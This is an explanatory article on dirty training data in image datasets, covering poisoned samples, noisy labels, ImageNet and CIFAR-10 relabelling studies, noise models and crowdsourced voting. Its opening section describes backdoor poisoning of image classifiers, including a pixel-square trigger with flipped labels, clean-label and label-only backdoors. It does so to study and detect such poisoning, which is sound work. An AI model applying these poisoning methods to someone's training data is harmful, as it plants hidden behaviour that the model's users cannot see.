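# Dirty training data in image datasets: poisoned samples, noisy labels and hybrids of the two

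## What counts as a dirty training sample

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". To build one, developers usually collect a large set of pictures, label each one, and use an algorithm to adjust the parameters of a deep neural network (many layers of simple arithmetic) until its answers mostly agree with the labels. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write the training set as $D = \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^N$, where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label and $N$ the number of pairs. They write the classifier as $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters. Image-text models learn from the same kind of pair, with a caption or other text in place of the class name.

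The algorithm learns only from these pairs, so if a photo of a dog carries the label "cat", training pushes the network towards answering "cat" for that photo, just as it would if the label were right. A *dirty sample* is a training pair that is mislabeled, deliberately manipulated, or both.

### Where the labels come from

Most labels come from people or software. People look at the pictures and choose or confirm a class, usually for a small payment per task. Software collects pictures from the web and labels them with the words that came with them, such as the search term that found the picture or the text beside it. Many datasets use both methods.

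CIFAR-10, a small dataset used in many experiments on dirty data, is one of these mixtures. *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) describes how it was made. Researchers at MIT and New York University had searched for every non-abstract English noun in WordNet, a lexical database, on several search engines and kept roughly the first 3,000 results for each. They shrank the resulting 80 million pictures to 32 by 32 pixels. Each picture had its search term as a rough label, and Krizhevsky calls these labels "extremely unreliable". His team then paid students to clean up part of the collection. Each student was given one class, looked through every picture found with the class name or a narrower term (for "ship", these include "ocean liner" and "frigate"), and removed the ones that did not belong. Students kept a picture only if someone asked what it showed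 would probably name that class, and they removed line drawings. They were paid by the hour, so they had no reason to rush, and the team checked every label afterwards, which is much more care than most datasets get.

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The training set has 50,000 images, exactly 5,000 per class, and the test set has the other 10,000.

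ImageNet is the larger dataset that recurs in this field. It too follows WordNet, and the project says it compiles lists of web images for each WordNet concept. Crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, did much of the labelling. The subset that researchers use most has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*. Experimenters often cut it down further. In *VDC*, a paper on a detector that checks each label against its image, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used 100 random classes for one test and ten dog breeds for another because they wanted the second set of classes to look alike.

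### The formal definitions

Zhu and colleagues sort dirty samples into poisoned samples, noisy labels and hybrids of the two. Write $(\hat{x}, \hat{y})$ for a pair as it should be, meaning the picture as collected and its true class, and $(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y})$ for the pair that ends up in the dataset. A *noisy label* is then a pair with

$$\tilde{x} = \hat{x}, \qquad \tilde{y} \neq \hat{y}.$$

The picture is untouched and the label is wrong, because a worker or a piece of labelling software made a mistake. For a *poisoned sample* they require

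$$\tilde{x} = g(x) \neq \hat{x}, \qquad \tilde{y} = y_t \neq \hat{y}.$$

Here $g$ is the attacker's change to the picture and $y_t$ is the *target class*, the label the attacker wants the network to predict. In one of their experiments, $g$ paints a white square of 3 by 3 pixels, the *trigger*, in the lower right corner of a CIFAR-10 image, and the label changes to "airplane". A network trained on enough of these pairs classifies ordinary pictures normally but predicts "airplane" when the square is present. This planted behaviour is a *backdoor*.

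Hybrids have no separate formula. Zhu and colleagues speak of "hybrid dirty samples" when an attacker poisons a dataset that already contains noisy labels. "Hybrid" describes the dataset better than it describes any single image-label pair, so *hybrid dataset* here means a dataset that contains both poisoned samples and noisy labels.

Both formulas contain the condition $\tilde{y} \neq \hat{y}$, so a wrong label is part of what Zhu and colleagues mean by a dirty sample. They present the mismatch between image and label as something they found all dirty samples to have in common, and their detector relies on it, but the mismatch follows almost directly from their definitions. As long as the trigger leaves the ship in the picture recognisable as a ship, the label "airplane" will contradict the image. How much real-world dirty data the claim covers depends on what the definitions leave out.

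### Cases that the definitions leave out

Zhu and colleagues explicitly restrict themselves to closed-set noise, which means that the true class of every image is on the list of labels. This assumption can fail even in CIFAR-10. Its "automobile" and "truck" classes both exclude pickup trucks, so a photo of a pickup that the students failed to filter out would have no correct label.

The other gaps become clear when one asks whether anything altered the image in a training pair, whether the label fits what the image shows, and whether any interference was deliberate.

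| Kind of sample | Altered image? | Fitting label? | Deliberate? | Example | Covered by Zhu and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sample | no | yes | no | A photo of a frog has the label "frog" | yes, as clean |
| Noisy label | no | no | no | A tired worker clicks "cat" under a photo of a small dog | yes |
| Dirty-label poisoning | yes | no | yes | Someone paints a white square on a photo of a ship and changes the label to "airplane" | yes |
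| Clean-label poisoning | yes | yes | yes | Someone adds a faint pattern to a photo of an airplane and leaves the label "airplane" | no |
| Label-only backdoor | no | no | yes | Someone with access to the label file changes "horse" to "dog" on selected photos and touches no picture | by the formula for noisy labels, though it is no accident |
| Image replaced by accident | yes | no | no | A web link that led to a photo of a truck now returns a grey "image not available" picture, and the label still reads "truck" | no |

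Comparing images with their labels to find dirty samples has a serious gap: it misses clean-label poisoning, in which the image and label agree. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is unsuitable for it. Other definitions include it. Abbasi and colleagues describe a poisoned example as $(T(x_i; \tau_i), y_i')$, where $T$ applies a trigger with settings $\tau_i$ and $y_i'$ is either the original label or one chosen by the attacker. But because their formula applies a trigger to every poisoned image, it excludes label-only backdoors, whose training images contain no trigger.

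In the label-only row, the formula for a noisy label (same picture, wrong class) covers both accidental errors and sabotage, because the image-label pair does not record how the label came to be wrong. This may not matter much for cleaning a dataset, since a wrong label is worth removing whoever put it there. It matters more for predicting the effects of the remaining errors, because an attacker, unlike a tired worker, chooses which labels to change.

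Attackers may also have goals other than a backdoor. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides poisoning by its purpose. Availability poisoning makes a model worse at everything, so that nobody can use it. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a small number of chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning changes it wherever a trigger appears. Plain label flipping, in which the attacker supplies wrong labels but leaves the inputs alone, can be used for availability poisoning, although NIST warns that it may take a large percentage of the training data. For a targeted attack, several mislabeled samples can be enough. Flipped labels of this sort give the same three answers in the table as a label-only backdoor, because the table sorts samples by what happened to them, not by the attacker's goal.

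The table leaves out two combinations of answers. In the first, a picture changes by accident while its label stays correct, as when a website compresses a photo and blurs it slightly. This is ordinary degradation, and the pair does not count as dirty here. In the second, someone deliberately skews the dataset by adding only genuine pictures with correct labels. This manipulates the selection of pairs without changing any of them.

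Other dataset faults fall outside the term for a similar reason. Classes can differ in size (by ImageNet's count, its classes range from 732 to 1,300 training images). The same photo can also appear many times, which is why Krizhevsky removed duplicates, including re-saved copies, from CIFAR-10. A violent or pornographic picture may be worth removing, but it is not dirty in this sense if nobody tampered with it and its label is accurate.

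### Counting dirty samples in CIFAR-10

Zhu and colleagues use a hybrid dataset of 50,000 images in their experiments, with airplane (class 0) as the target class. They poison 500 images in each of the other nine classes, which is 10% of each class, and no airplanes. This makes 4,500 poisoned samples, a *poisoning rate* of 9%. They also add 5,000 noisy labels, a *noise rate* of 10%.

The two amounts are close, but they are distributed very differently across the dataset. All 4,500 poisoned images are labeled "airplane", alongside 5,000 real airplanes, so 47% of the images with that label show something else before any noise is added. If the noise is spread evenly over the classes, each of the ten labels gets only about 500 wrong images.

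Together that is 9,500 dirty samples, or 19% of the training set, if no image is counted twice, though some could be. For example, a photo of an airplane may already have the noisy label "bird" when the attacker, going by the labels, picks it as one of the 500 birds to poison. The attacker adds the white square and changes the label to "airplane", which happens to be correct. The pair now carries a trigger but fits neither of the two formulas. With evenly spread noise, this would happen to about 50 images, few enough to ignore in the total.

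### Four measures

Two of the standard measures evaluate the trained model, and two evaluate a detector, a method that searches the training set and flags samples as dirty.

*Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. Abbasi and colleagues write it as a probability over a test set that the model did not train on:

$$\mathrm{CA} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{test}}}[f_\theta(x) = y].$$

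*Attack success rate* is the share of test images carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the target class:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr_{x\sim D_{\text{test}}}[f_\theta(T(x;\tau)) = y_{\text{tgt}}].$$

Read literally, this second formula includes images that already belong to the target class. A tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images are airplanes, so a perfect model without a backdoor would still score 10%. Experimenters usually exclude those images. Zhu and colleagues presumably did too, since some of their models score below 1%.

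A backdoor hardly shows in clean accuracy, so attack success rate has to be measured separately. Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 with 9% of the samples poisoned by the white square. Its clean accuracy was 92.33% and its attack success rate was 96.31%. After their detector had removed the samples it flagged, a newly trained network had a clean accuracy of 93.32% and an attack success rate of 0.86%. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have seen a difference of one percentage point and probably put it down to chance.

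For a detector, the *true positive rate* is the share of dirty samples that it flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of clean samples that it flags by mistake:

$$\mathrm{TPR} = \frac{\text{dirty samples flagged}}{\text{all dirty samples}}, \qquad \mathrm{FPR} = \frac{\text{clean samples flagged}}{\text{all clean samples}}.$$

The two rates are easy to misread together because they have different denominators. Suppose a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. On the hybrid dataset above, with 9,500 dirty and 40,500 clean samples, it flags 9,025 dirty images and 2,025 clean ones, so about 18% of the images it flags are clean. Zhu and colleagues also test a lighter attack, with 50 poisoned images per class, 450 in all. On that dataset, with no label noise added, the same detector would flag about 428 poisoned images and 2,480 clean ones, so about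 85% of the flagged images would be clean even though its two rates are unchanged.

The true positive rate also depends on what the experimenter counts as dirty. Suppose a tool flags every poisoned image in CIFAR-10 but none of the noisy labels. It would score 100% if only the 4,500 poisoned samples counted as dirty, but 47% if the 5,000 noisy labels counted too.

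## When a label is wrong, and the kinds of label noise

A label is noisy if $\tilde{y} \neq \hat{y}$, where $\tilde{y}$ is the recorded label and $\hat{y}$ is the image's true class. This definition only works if the image has exactly one true class, and many images in ImageNet don't.

### Hard cases

*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes a picture labelled "computer mouse". The picture shows a mouse, but it also shows objects from at least 11 other ImageNet classes, including a keyboard, a printer and a desk, and it isn't clear which object is the main one. The label is incomplete, but it would be odd to call it wrong.

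Other classes overlap in meaning. ImageNet separates "laptop" from "notebook", although WordNet defines both as small portable computers and adds only that a laptop fits on one's lap. When Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to class names, on the training images labeled "laptop", it matched 44.6% of them to "notebook" and only 35.8% to "laptop". WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but the images in that class show ordinary sunglasses, which also have their own class. Swapping the labels of two classes that cover the same objects is hardly an error.

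WordNet defines "tiger cat" as a domestic cat with a striped coat. The class also contains small wild cats from Central and South America, which people call tiger cats too, and actual tigers, which have a separate class. The tigers are plainly mislabeled, but whether the wild cats are depends on which meaning of "tiger cat" one accepts.

A photo of a look-alike species has a correct label, but most people can't tell which one it is. One ImageNet validation image is labelled "Saharan horned viper". The annotators of a later relabelling project traced the photo to a wildlife biologist based in Utah and concluded that it shows a sidewinder, an American snake that evolved to look almost the same. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) reports that 12.3% of ImageNet's wildlife validation images are mislabelled, including egrets labelled "crane". Some pictures show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes, so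 every available label is wrong.

Most of these cases can be handled by defining a label as wrong if no object in the image belongs to its class or to a duplicate of that class. Under this definition, "mouse" is correct, "laptop" is correct for a notebook computer, and an image with no ImageNet object always has a wrong label.

To apply the definition, someone still has to decide what each class means. In the validation set, all the images labeled "canoe" show kayaks. These labels are all wrong by the dictionary meaning of "canoe", but they would all be correct if the class were defined by its images and renamed "kayak".

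### ReImageNet

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabeled all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, which researchers normally use to test models. They call the result ReImageNet.

ImageNet's original crowd workers only confirmed or rejected one proposed label per image. Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators and sorted the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes, so that nobody had to remember the whole list. Before labelling a group, the annotator looked through its images and wrote a working definition of each class. The team preferred to rename a class rather than discard images. For example, "ear, spike" means a spike of grain in WordNet, but nearly all its images show corn.

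The annotator then went through the images one by one and drew a box around each object that stood out at first sight and belonged to an ImageNet class. The team had originally planned to mark every object, but dropped the plan because some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide, and the labels came to depend on how hard each annotator searched. A detection program suggested boxes, and OpenCLIP supplied a list of 20 likely classes. Annotators could also mark an object as "not sure" or record that the image showed no ImageNet class. To check consistency, the team gave several annotators the same images without telling them.

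| Classes found in the image | Original label is among them | Original label is not among them |
|---|---|---|
| One | 28,685 | 2,763 |
| Several | 15,279 | 1,387 |
| None | – | 1,886 |

According to the paper's main figures, about 12% of the original labels are incorrect, 33.3% of the images have several valid labels and 3.8% contain no ImageNet object. These groups overlap. The right-hand column adds up to 6,036 images, or 12.1%, so the 12% already includes the 3.8%. The 33.3% can't be added to the error rate because 92% of the images with several valid labels have a correct original label.

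These numbers may be unreliable, because the annotators are not experts on animals and the software's suggestions may have influenced them. The same group had earlier relabeled 625 of the classes. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report that when annotators rechecked images where GPT-4o, a model that handles both text and images, disagreed with them, they adopted the model's answer or added it to their own in about half the cases. Disputed images are the most likely to be mislabeled, so this doesn't mean that half of all the new labels were wrong, but careful relabeling clearly leaves some errors. Volkov and colleagues have since started a second pass with suggestions from newer models, which was unfinished when they published.

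ReImageNet covers only the validation set, so this result doesn't directly describe the training data. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), an earlier relabelling study, treats validation images as a sufficient guide to systematic problems in the training set, since ImageNet's makers used the same procedure for both. That seems fair for the general kinds of error but less safe for error rates, because the training images labeled "canoe" mostly do show canoes. Volkov and colleagues make no claim about the training set, and the 12% figure is at best a rough guide to it.

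### A second set of judges

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) had already relabelled the same images. Their labels, called ReaL for "reassessed labels", can be used to check how much the verdict depends on the judges.

They used classifiers to propose candidate labels. Five experts labeled 256 images, and the team picked six models, from a pool of 19, whose combined proposals included 97.1% of the experts' labels. If all the models agreed with the original label, the team kept it without human review. That left 24,889 images for crowd workers. Five workers did each task, answering yes, no or maybe to each of up to eight candidate labels for an image. A statistical model then combined the answers, allowing for each worker's estimated error rate. For images originally labeled as animals, the team counted the original label as a sixth vote, because identifying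 species often requires expert knowledge. In the end, 3,163 images had no accepted label.

Guo (2026) compared the two relabellings in *Hard or Mislabeled?* and found that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong under ReImageNet and 15.7% under ReaL. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right or wrong for 86% of images. The ReImageNet figure is slightly lower than the 12% Volkov and colleagues reported, probably because Guo set aside the 2% of images with an unsure annotation.

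That 86% agreement is high partly because most labels are right. Two relabellings that rejected labels at random, at the same rates as these two, would agree on 77% of images. Among the 48,912 images that Guo kept, 3,008 have a wrong label under both relabellings, 2,402 only under ReImageNet and 4,448 only under ReaL. So both relabellings reject just 31% of the 9,858 labels that at least one rejects.

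Some of the disagreement comes from the methods. Guo attributes ReaL's higher count mainly to the 6% of images for which its workers accepted none of the proposed classes, whereas ReImageNet's annotators could draw a box around any noticeable object. ReaL could also have missed errors, because it kept about half of the original labels without human review, and an error that all six models shared would have survived. ReaL found multiple valid labels less often too, in 14.9% of images by Volkov and colleagues' count, compared with 33.3% for ReImageNet.

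On a cautious reading, around 6% of the validation labels are very likely wrong, because both relabellings reject them, and another 14% are open to dispute. A single figure such as 12% doesn't show how many individual verdicts would change with different judges.

### Mislabeled images and hard images

When good classifiers all get an image wrong, the image may be hard (an unusual angle, or an object mostly out of view) or its label may be wrong. The score doesn't distinguish the two. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed every remaining mistake of a few top models on ImageNet and concluded that nearly half were not mistakes. Another 40% were obvious errors to human reviewers, so the labels don't explain everything.

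Guo measured the same problem with many more models. The experiment ran 66 supervised classifiers (trained on ImageNet's own labels) on the validation images, and all 66 failed to predict the original label for 1,892 of them. ReImageNet has a definite verdict on 1,833 of these, and 61% of those have a wrong label (69% under ReaL). Another 26% have a correct label but show several labeled objects, so many of the classifiers may have named a different one. Only 11% are correctly labeled pictures of a single object that none of the models recognised. A test of difficult cases built from these 1,892 images would therefore consist mostly of mislabeled images.

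Guo links the quantities with the formula

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the share of wrong labels among the failures (the images that all the models fail), $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, $c$ is the share of all wrongly labeled images that are failures, and $f$ is the share of all images that are failures. Multiplying $\pi$ by $c$ gives the wrongly labeled failures as a share of the whole set, and dividing by $f$ turns that into a share of the failures, which is $\theta$.

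For the 66 classifiers, $\pi$ is 0.111, $f$ is 1,833 out of 48,912, or 0.0375, and $\theta$ is 0.61. Solving for $c$ gives about 0.207:

$$\frac{0.111 \times 0.207}{0.0375} \approx 0.61.$$

About 21% of the wrongly labeled images are therefore misclassified by all 66 classifiers. The same counts give 1.6% for correctly labeled images. This difference raises the label error rate from 11% among all images to 61% among those that all 66 classifiers misclassify.

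"All 66 models fail" can also serve as a detector of wrong labels, with a true positive rate $c$ of 21% and a false positive rate of 1.6%. If one ResNet-50, an ordinary classifier, replaces the 66 models, the detector flags 11,518 images, of which 27.6% have a wrong label. By the same arithmetic, it finds 59% of the wrong labels but also flags 19% of the correct ones.

79% of the wrong labels get past the stricter test. A wrong label gets past only if at least one of the 66 classifiers predicts it, which may happen often because the classifiers learned from labels produced by much the same process. Beyer and colleagues found evidence for this kind of learning in images with several valid labels. For the class "desktop computer", a model that chose at random among the valid labels would match ImageNet's label about 30% of the time, but two of the best models matched it 71.1% of the time. They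 had apparently learned which of the valid labels ImageNet tends to use. A classifier that has learned ImageNet's labeling patterns may well repeat its errors too, though Guo did not test this explanation.

Guo's study is new, its code has not been released, and the paper states that AI coding agents designed and ran the experiments under the author's direction. But the main finding holds on other images. ImageNet-V2 is a later set of 10,000 pictures that imitates the validation set. The same 66 classifiers all failed on 726 of them, and according to an independent human relabelling, 67% of those 726 had wrong labels.

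CIFAR-10 is much cleaner. Guo checked its test labels against CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human votes per test image, and counted a label as wrong if the most common vote was for another class. By this measure, 0.8% of the labels were wrong, which fits the care that Krizhevsky's team took.

### Noise models and the transition matrix

Testing a method against label noise requires knowing which labels are wrong, and for most large datasets nobody does. Experimenters therefore often take a dataset they trust and corrupt its labels on purpose, following a *noise model*, a rule for how likely each error is. The usual way to write one down is a *transition matrix*, as in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016), which uses the matrix to correct the training procedure. Its entry

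$$T_{ij} = \Pr(\tilde{y} = j \mid \hat{y} = i)$$

is the probability that an image of true class $i$ gets the label $j$. Each row adds up to 1, and the diagonal holds the probabilities that the label is right.

Under *symmetric noise*, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. With $K$ classes and a noise rate $\rho$, this means

$$T_{ii} = 1 - \rho, \qquad T_{ij} = \frac{\rho}{K-1} \quad (i \neq j).$$

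Under *asymmetric noise*, a class is confused mainly with particular other classes. Li and Zhu (2024), in *Noisy Label Processing for Classification*, give the example of birds in CIFAR-10, which experimenters relabel as airplanes, and of handwritten digits, where a 7 becomes a 1. In the simplest version, every error in a class goes to the same wrong class. For ten classes and 40% noise, the two matrices look like this:

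$$T_{\text{sym}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.044 & \cdots & 0.044 \\ 0.044 & 0.6 & \cdots & 0.044 \\ \vdots & \vdots & \ddots & \vdots \\ 0.044 & 0.044 & \cdots & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T_{\text{asym}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 & 0 & \cdots & 0 \\ 0 & 0.6 & 0.4 & \cdots & 0 \\ \vdots & \vdots & \vdots & \ddots & \vdots \\ 0.4 & 0 & 0 & \cdots & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the symmetric matrix each wrong class receives $0.4/9$, or about 4.4%. In the asymmetric one, a single wrong class receives the whole 40%.

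At 40% noise on CIFAR-10's training set, which has 5,000 images per class, either matrix leaves 3,000 cats labeled "cat". Symmetric noise spreads the other 2,000 over the other nine classes, about 222 in each. If asymmetric noise turns cats into dogs, all 2,000 are labeled "dog", along with the 3,000 dogs that kept their label. Among true cats, the right label is 13.5 times as common as the next most common label under symmetric noise, but only 1.5 times as common under asymmetric noise. The right label remains the most common one up to a noise rate of 90% under symmetric noise, but only up to 50% under asymmetric noise. A description of an experiment therefore needs to include the type of noise as well as the rate.

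Li and Zhu distinguish two kinds of "symmetric" noise, depending on whether the random new label can be the true one. If it can, and an experimenter redraws 40% of the labels from all ten classes, about a tenth of the new labels will be correct by chance, so the real noise rate is about 36%.

ImageNet's errors look asymmetric. OpenCLIP classified 23.8% of the training images labeled "tiger cat" as tigers, which Kisel and colleagues accept as an estimate of the share of tigers in that class. It classified 99.2% of the images labeled "tiger" as tigers, and none as tiger cats. These are percentages of the images with each recorded label, whereas the transition matrix gives the probability of each label for a given true class. If both classes have the same number of images and no other class contains tigers, the probability that a tiger is labeled "tiger cat" is $0.238/(0.238+0.992)$, or about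 19%. The probability that a tiger cat is labeled "tiger" is close to zero.

A transition matrix treats all tigers alike, which is often unrealistic. A sharp photo of a tiger's face is harder to mislabel than a striped back in tall grass. Under *instance-dependent noise*, the probability of an error depends on the individual image $x$ as well as its class:

$$T_{ij}(x) = \Pr(\tilde{y} = j \mid \hat{y} = i, x).$$

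The ordinary matrix $T$ contains only the average of these probabilities over each class. Suppose 40% of the cats in a dataset are labeled "dog". Every cat photo may have had a 40% chance of getting that label, or the blurry 40% may have been certain to get it while the rest had no chance. $T$ is the same in both cases, even though the errors in the second case depend on whether the photo is blurry.

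One way to produce instance-dependent noise artificially is to train a network on clean labels, save its predictions at several stages, and use its average mistakes to decide which labels to change and what to change them to. Li and Zhu object that this imitates the mistakes of networks rather than people. Another way is to pay people to relabel a known dataset and keep their errors. CIFAR-10N contains labels collected this way for CIFAR-10's training images. This method is more realistic but expensive for large datasets.

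### Open-set noise

All these matrices assume closed-set noise, in which a mislabeled image's true class is on the class list. *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* (2018) introduced the term *open-set* for noise in which the image belongs to no class on the list. Its examples are a zoo map and a cartoon character among images labeled "cat" or "jasmine".

Zhou, Li and Li (2026), in *Content Diversity-guided Ambiguity Mitigation for Open-Set Noisy Label Learning*, define the two cases formally. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of classes, $\hat{y}$ a sample's true class and $\tilde{y}$ its given label. A closed-set noisy sample has $\hat{y} \in \mathcal{C}$ and $\tilde{y} \neq \hat{y}$. An open-set sample has $\hat{y} \notin \mathcal{C}$, so its label must be wrong. One could add a row for "none of these classes" to the transition matrix, but no matching column, because no such label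 exists.

Zhou and colleagues point out that a closed-set sample can still be useful for training once its label is corrected, while an open-set sample has no correct label and should be removed during cleaning.

Many of ImageNet's label errors are open-set. ReImageNet found no valid class for 1,886 of its 6,036 wrongly labeled images (31%), so these errors fall outside Zhu and colleagues' closed-set definition. Whether an error is open-set depends on the dataset's class list, though. A compact camera is an open-set object in ImageNet only because the dataset's creators happened not to include that class.

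### Does an image have one true label?

One objection to these noise models is that they assume each image has a single true class, $\hat{y}$, which the labelling process then corrupts. According to ReImageNet, 37% of ImageNet's validation images don't have exactly one valid class: a third have several, and 3.8% have none. Volkov and colleagues argue that picking one label for an image with several objects is often arbitrary, and that in ImageNet the choice typically reflects the search query that found the image. On this view, many apparent label errors are disagreements with an arbitrary choice.

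Labels can still be wrong, even though the objection is right about $\hat{y}$. One can replace the true class with a set $L$ of valid classes and call a label wrong when $\tilde{y} \notin L$. ReaL and ReImageNet do this, and the tigers labeled "tiger cat" remain errors under this definition. It also makes evaluation fairer to models. On the images with at least one valid class, GPT-5.4, a language model that accepts images, scores 72.5% if it has to match the original label and 77.6% if it can match any label in ReImageNet's set.

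Sets of labels also have drawbacks. A model gets credit for naming any object in a crowded picture, however minor, which makes the score more lenient. For a stricter test, Volkov and colleagues also cut out 38,628 regions that each contain exactly one annotated object. A set also has to be complete to be fair, and that depends on how thoroughly the annotators looked.

Sets of labels are also a poor fit for doubt about a single object, since a blurred animal that might be a cat or a dog isn't both. A distribution of human votes is more informative. With 50 votes per image, as in CIFAR-10H, a dataset can record that 26 people saw a cat and 24 saw a dog. Guo's rule, which goes by the most common vote, would count "dog" as wrong for that image, even though two changed votes would reverse the result. With the full distribution, one can treat the image as ambiguous and call a label wrong only if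 hardly anyone chose it.

Guo distinguishes disputed answers from wrong ones in VQA v2, a collection of questions about pictures with ten human answers each. In 19% of the sampled questions, fewer than half of the people gave the official answer, and Guo calls these official answers disputed.

Votes help less when the voters lack the relevant knowledge. Volkov and colleagues cite earlier work that found one expert label was better than the average of ten crowd labels for fine-grained categories such as bird species. For the sidewinder labeled as a Saharan horned viper, more votes from non-experts would mainly have reflected how similar the two snakes look.

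## How crowdsourcing and web scraping produce wrong labels

Each label in ImageNet came from the search query that found the image, and workers could only keep or reject the image. A wrong label is therefore usually a bad search result that enough workers approved, whether through carelessness or for another reason.

### Searching for candidates

To collect the images for *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) sent each class's WordNet synonyms to several image search engines. The engines returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so the team added words from the parent class (for "whippet", also "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound") and translated the queries into other languages, including Chinese and Spanish. After removing duplicates, they had more than 10,000 candidates per class on average. They gathered this many because they wanted 500 to 1,000 good images per class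 and expected about 90% of search results to be wrong.

Some of the bad results come from the query itself. Kisel and colleagues point out that ImageNet has one class for crane the bird and another for crane the machine, so a search for one can easily return the other. A query can also return images that match the label but lack variety. In ImageNet's validation set, 34 of the 50 "planetarium" images show the same building in Buenos Aires, so the images mostly test whether a network recognises that building.

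### A leading question

The team then posted the candidate images on Mechanical Turk. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries reviewed them over several years, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Each worker saw a set of images for one class, with the WordNet definition and a link to Wikipedia, and selected every image that contained the object. The instructions encouraged workers to select an image even if the object was partly hidden or the scene cluttered, because the team wanted varied pictures.

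ImageNet's crowd workers weren't told what the other classes were. A worker asked whether a picture shows an assault rifle may well say yes to an ordinary rifle, without knowing that "rifle" is a separate class. ImageNet also has 24 breeds of terrier, and most people would accept a picture of the wrong breed if they saw only one breed name.

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* measured this effect on 10,000 validation images. It repeated the original labeling task, but showed workers several possible labels for each image, one at a time. For nearly 40% of the images, workers confirmed another label at least as often as the ImageNet label. This was partly because some images contain several objects, but workers also confirmed as many as ten classes for what they saw as a single object. When a new group saw the likely labels side by side and had to pick one per object, they selected far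 fewer labels. The form of the question therefore produces errors even when workers are careful.

Unclear class names make wrong labels more likely. WordNet defines a tabby as a cat with a grey or tawny coat "mottled with black", and many of the striped cats in "tiger cat" fit that description. OpenCLIP assigned 57.2% of the "tiger cat" training images to "tabby" and only 6.9% to "tiger cat". A worker who confirmed either name for a striped cat would have followed the instructions.

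Lack of expertise matters most for animals. In their study of language models as classifiers, Kisel and colleagues summarise an expert's relabelling of four classes from the weasel family. More than half of the "weasel" images had a wrong label, and only about a third of the "polecat" images showed the European polecat, which the class is supposed to contain. Almost all the "black-footed ferret" images showed pet ferrets. Black-footed ferrets are endangered and pet ferrets are common, so the search engines probably returned mostly pets, and few workers could have told the difference.

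Some workers rush, ignore the instructions or, in rare cases, sabotage the task. Payment per task rewards speed. Wrongly rejecting a picture only makes the dataset smaller, but a worker who clicks on everything helps every mislabeled picture get in.

### Counting votes

The usual protection against individual mistakes is to ask several people and take the majority answer. Suppose the question is yes-or-no, and each of $n$ workers is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. For odd $n$, the majority is right with probability

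$$\sum_{k>n/2} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.8^k\, 0.2^{\,n-k}.$$

If three workers label an image independently and each is right 80% of the time, the probability that a majority chooses the correct label is $0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$. With five workers it is $0.8^5 + 5 \times 0.8^4 \times 0.2 + 10 \times 0.8^3 \times 0.2^2 \approx 0.942$. The error rate therefore falls from 20% with one worker to 10.4% with three and 5.8% with five.

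Majority voting helps this much only if workers make errors independently. Suppose instead that 10% of the images are deceptive, like the pet ferrets, and each worker labels only 20% of those correctly but 86.7% of the others, so average accuracy is still 80%. Three votes now give the right answer for 86.7% of all images and five votes for 88.9%. More votes can't raise this above 90%, because the majority is nearly always wrong about the deceptive images. Adding votes even makes the labels on those images less accurate, with the majority right on 10.4% of them with three workers and 5.8% with five.

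Deng and colleagues didn't use a fixed number of votes. For each class, at least ten workers voted on a first batch of images, and the team used those votes to estimate how likely an image was to be good after any given combination of answers. They then collected votes on each remaining image until this probability passed a threshold. Their published figures for two classes include these:

| Votes so far | Chance that it is a cat | Chance that it is a Burmese cat |
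|---|---|---|
| One no | 7% | 23% |
| One yes, one no | 46% | 49% |
| One yes | 85% | 69% |
| Two yes | 97% | 83% |
| Three yes | 99% | 90% |

The Burmese cat column contains signs of shared errors. If votes were independent, each yes would multiply the odds that the image is good by the same factor, and the three rows with at most one yes would determine the other two. Let $O_Y$, $O_N$ and $O_{YN}$ be the odds after one yes, after one no and after one of each, and let $O_0$ be the odds before any vote. Then

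$$O_0 = \frac{O_Y\, O_N}{O_{YN}} = \frac{2.23 \times 0.299}{0.961} \approx 0.69, \qquad O_{YYY} = \frac{O_Y^3}{O_0^2} \approx 23.$$

Odds of 23 to 1 are a probability of 96%, but the table gives 90%. After three yes votes, one image in ten is still not a Burmese cat, instead of the one in 25 that those odds imply. The same look-alike cats probably fooled several workers. The true error rate may be higher, since Deng and colleagues seem to have judged which images were good from the workers' votes alone. A mistake that most workers made would not show up in the table.

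### The Dawid–Skene model

ImageNet adjusts its vote thresholds for hard classes but gives every worker's vote the same weight. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each person's reliability even when the right answers are unknown. They illustrated it with anaesthetists who assessed the same patients.

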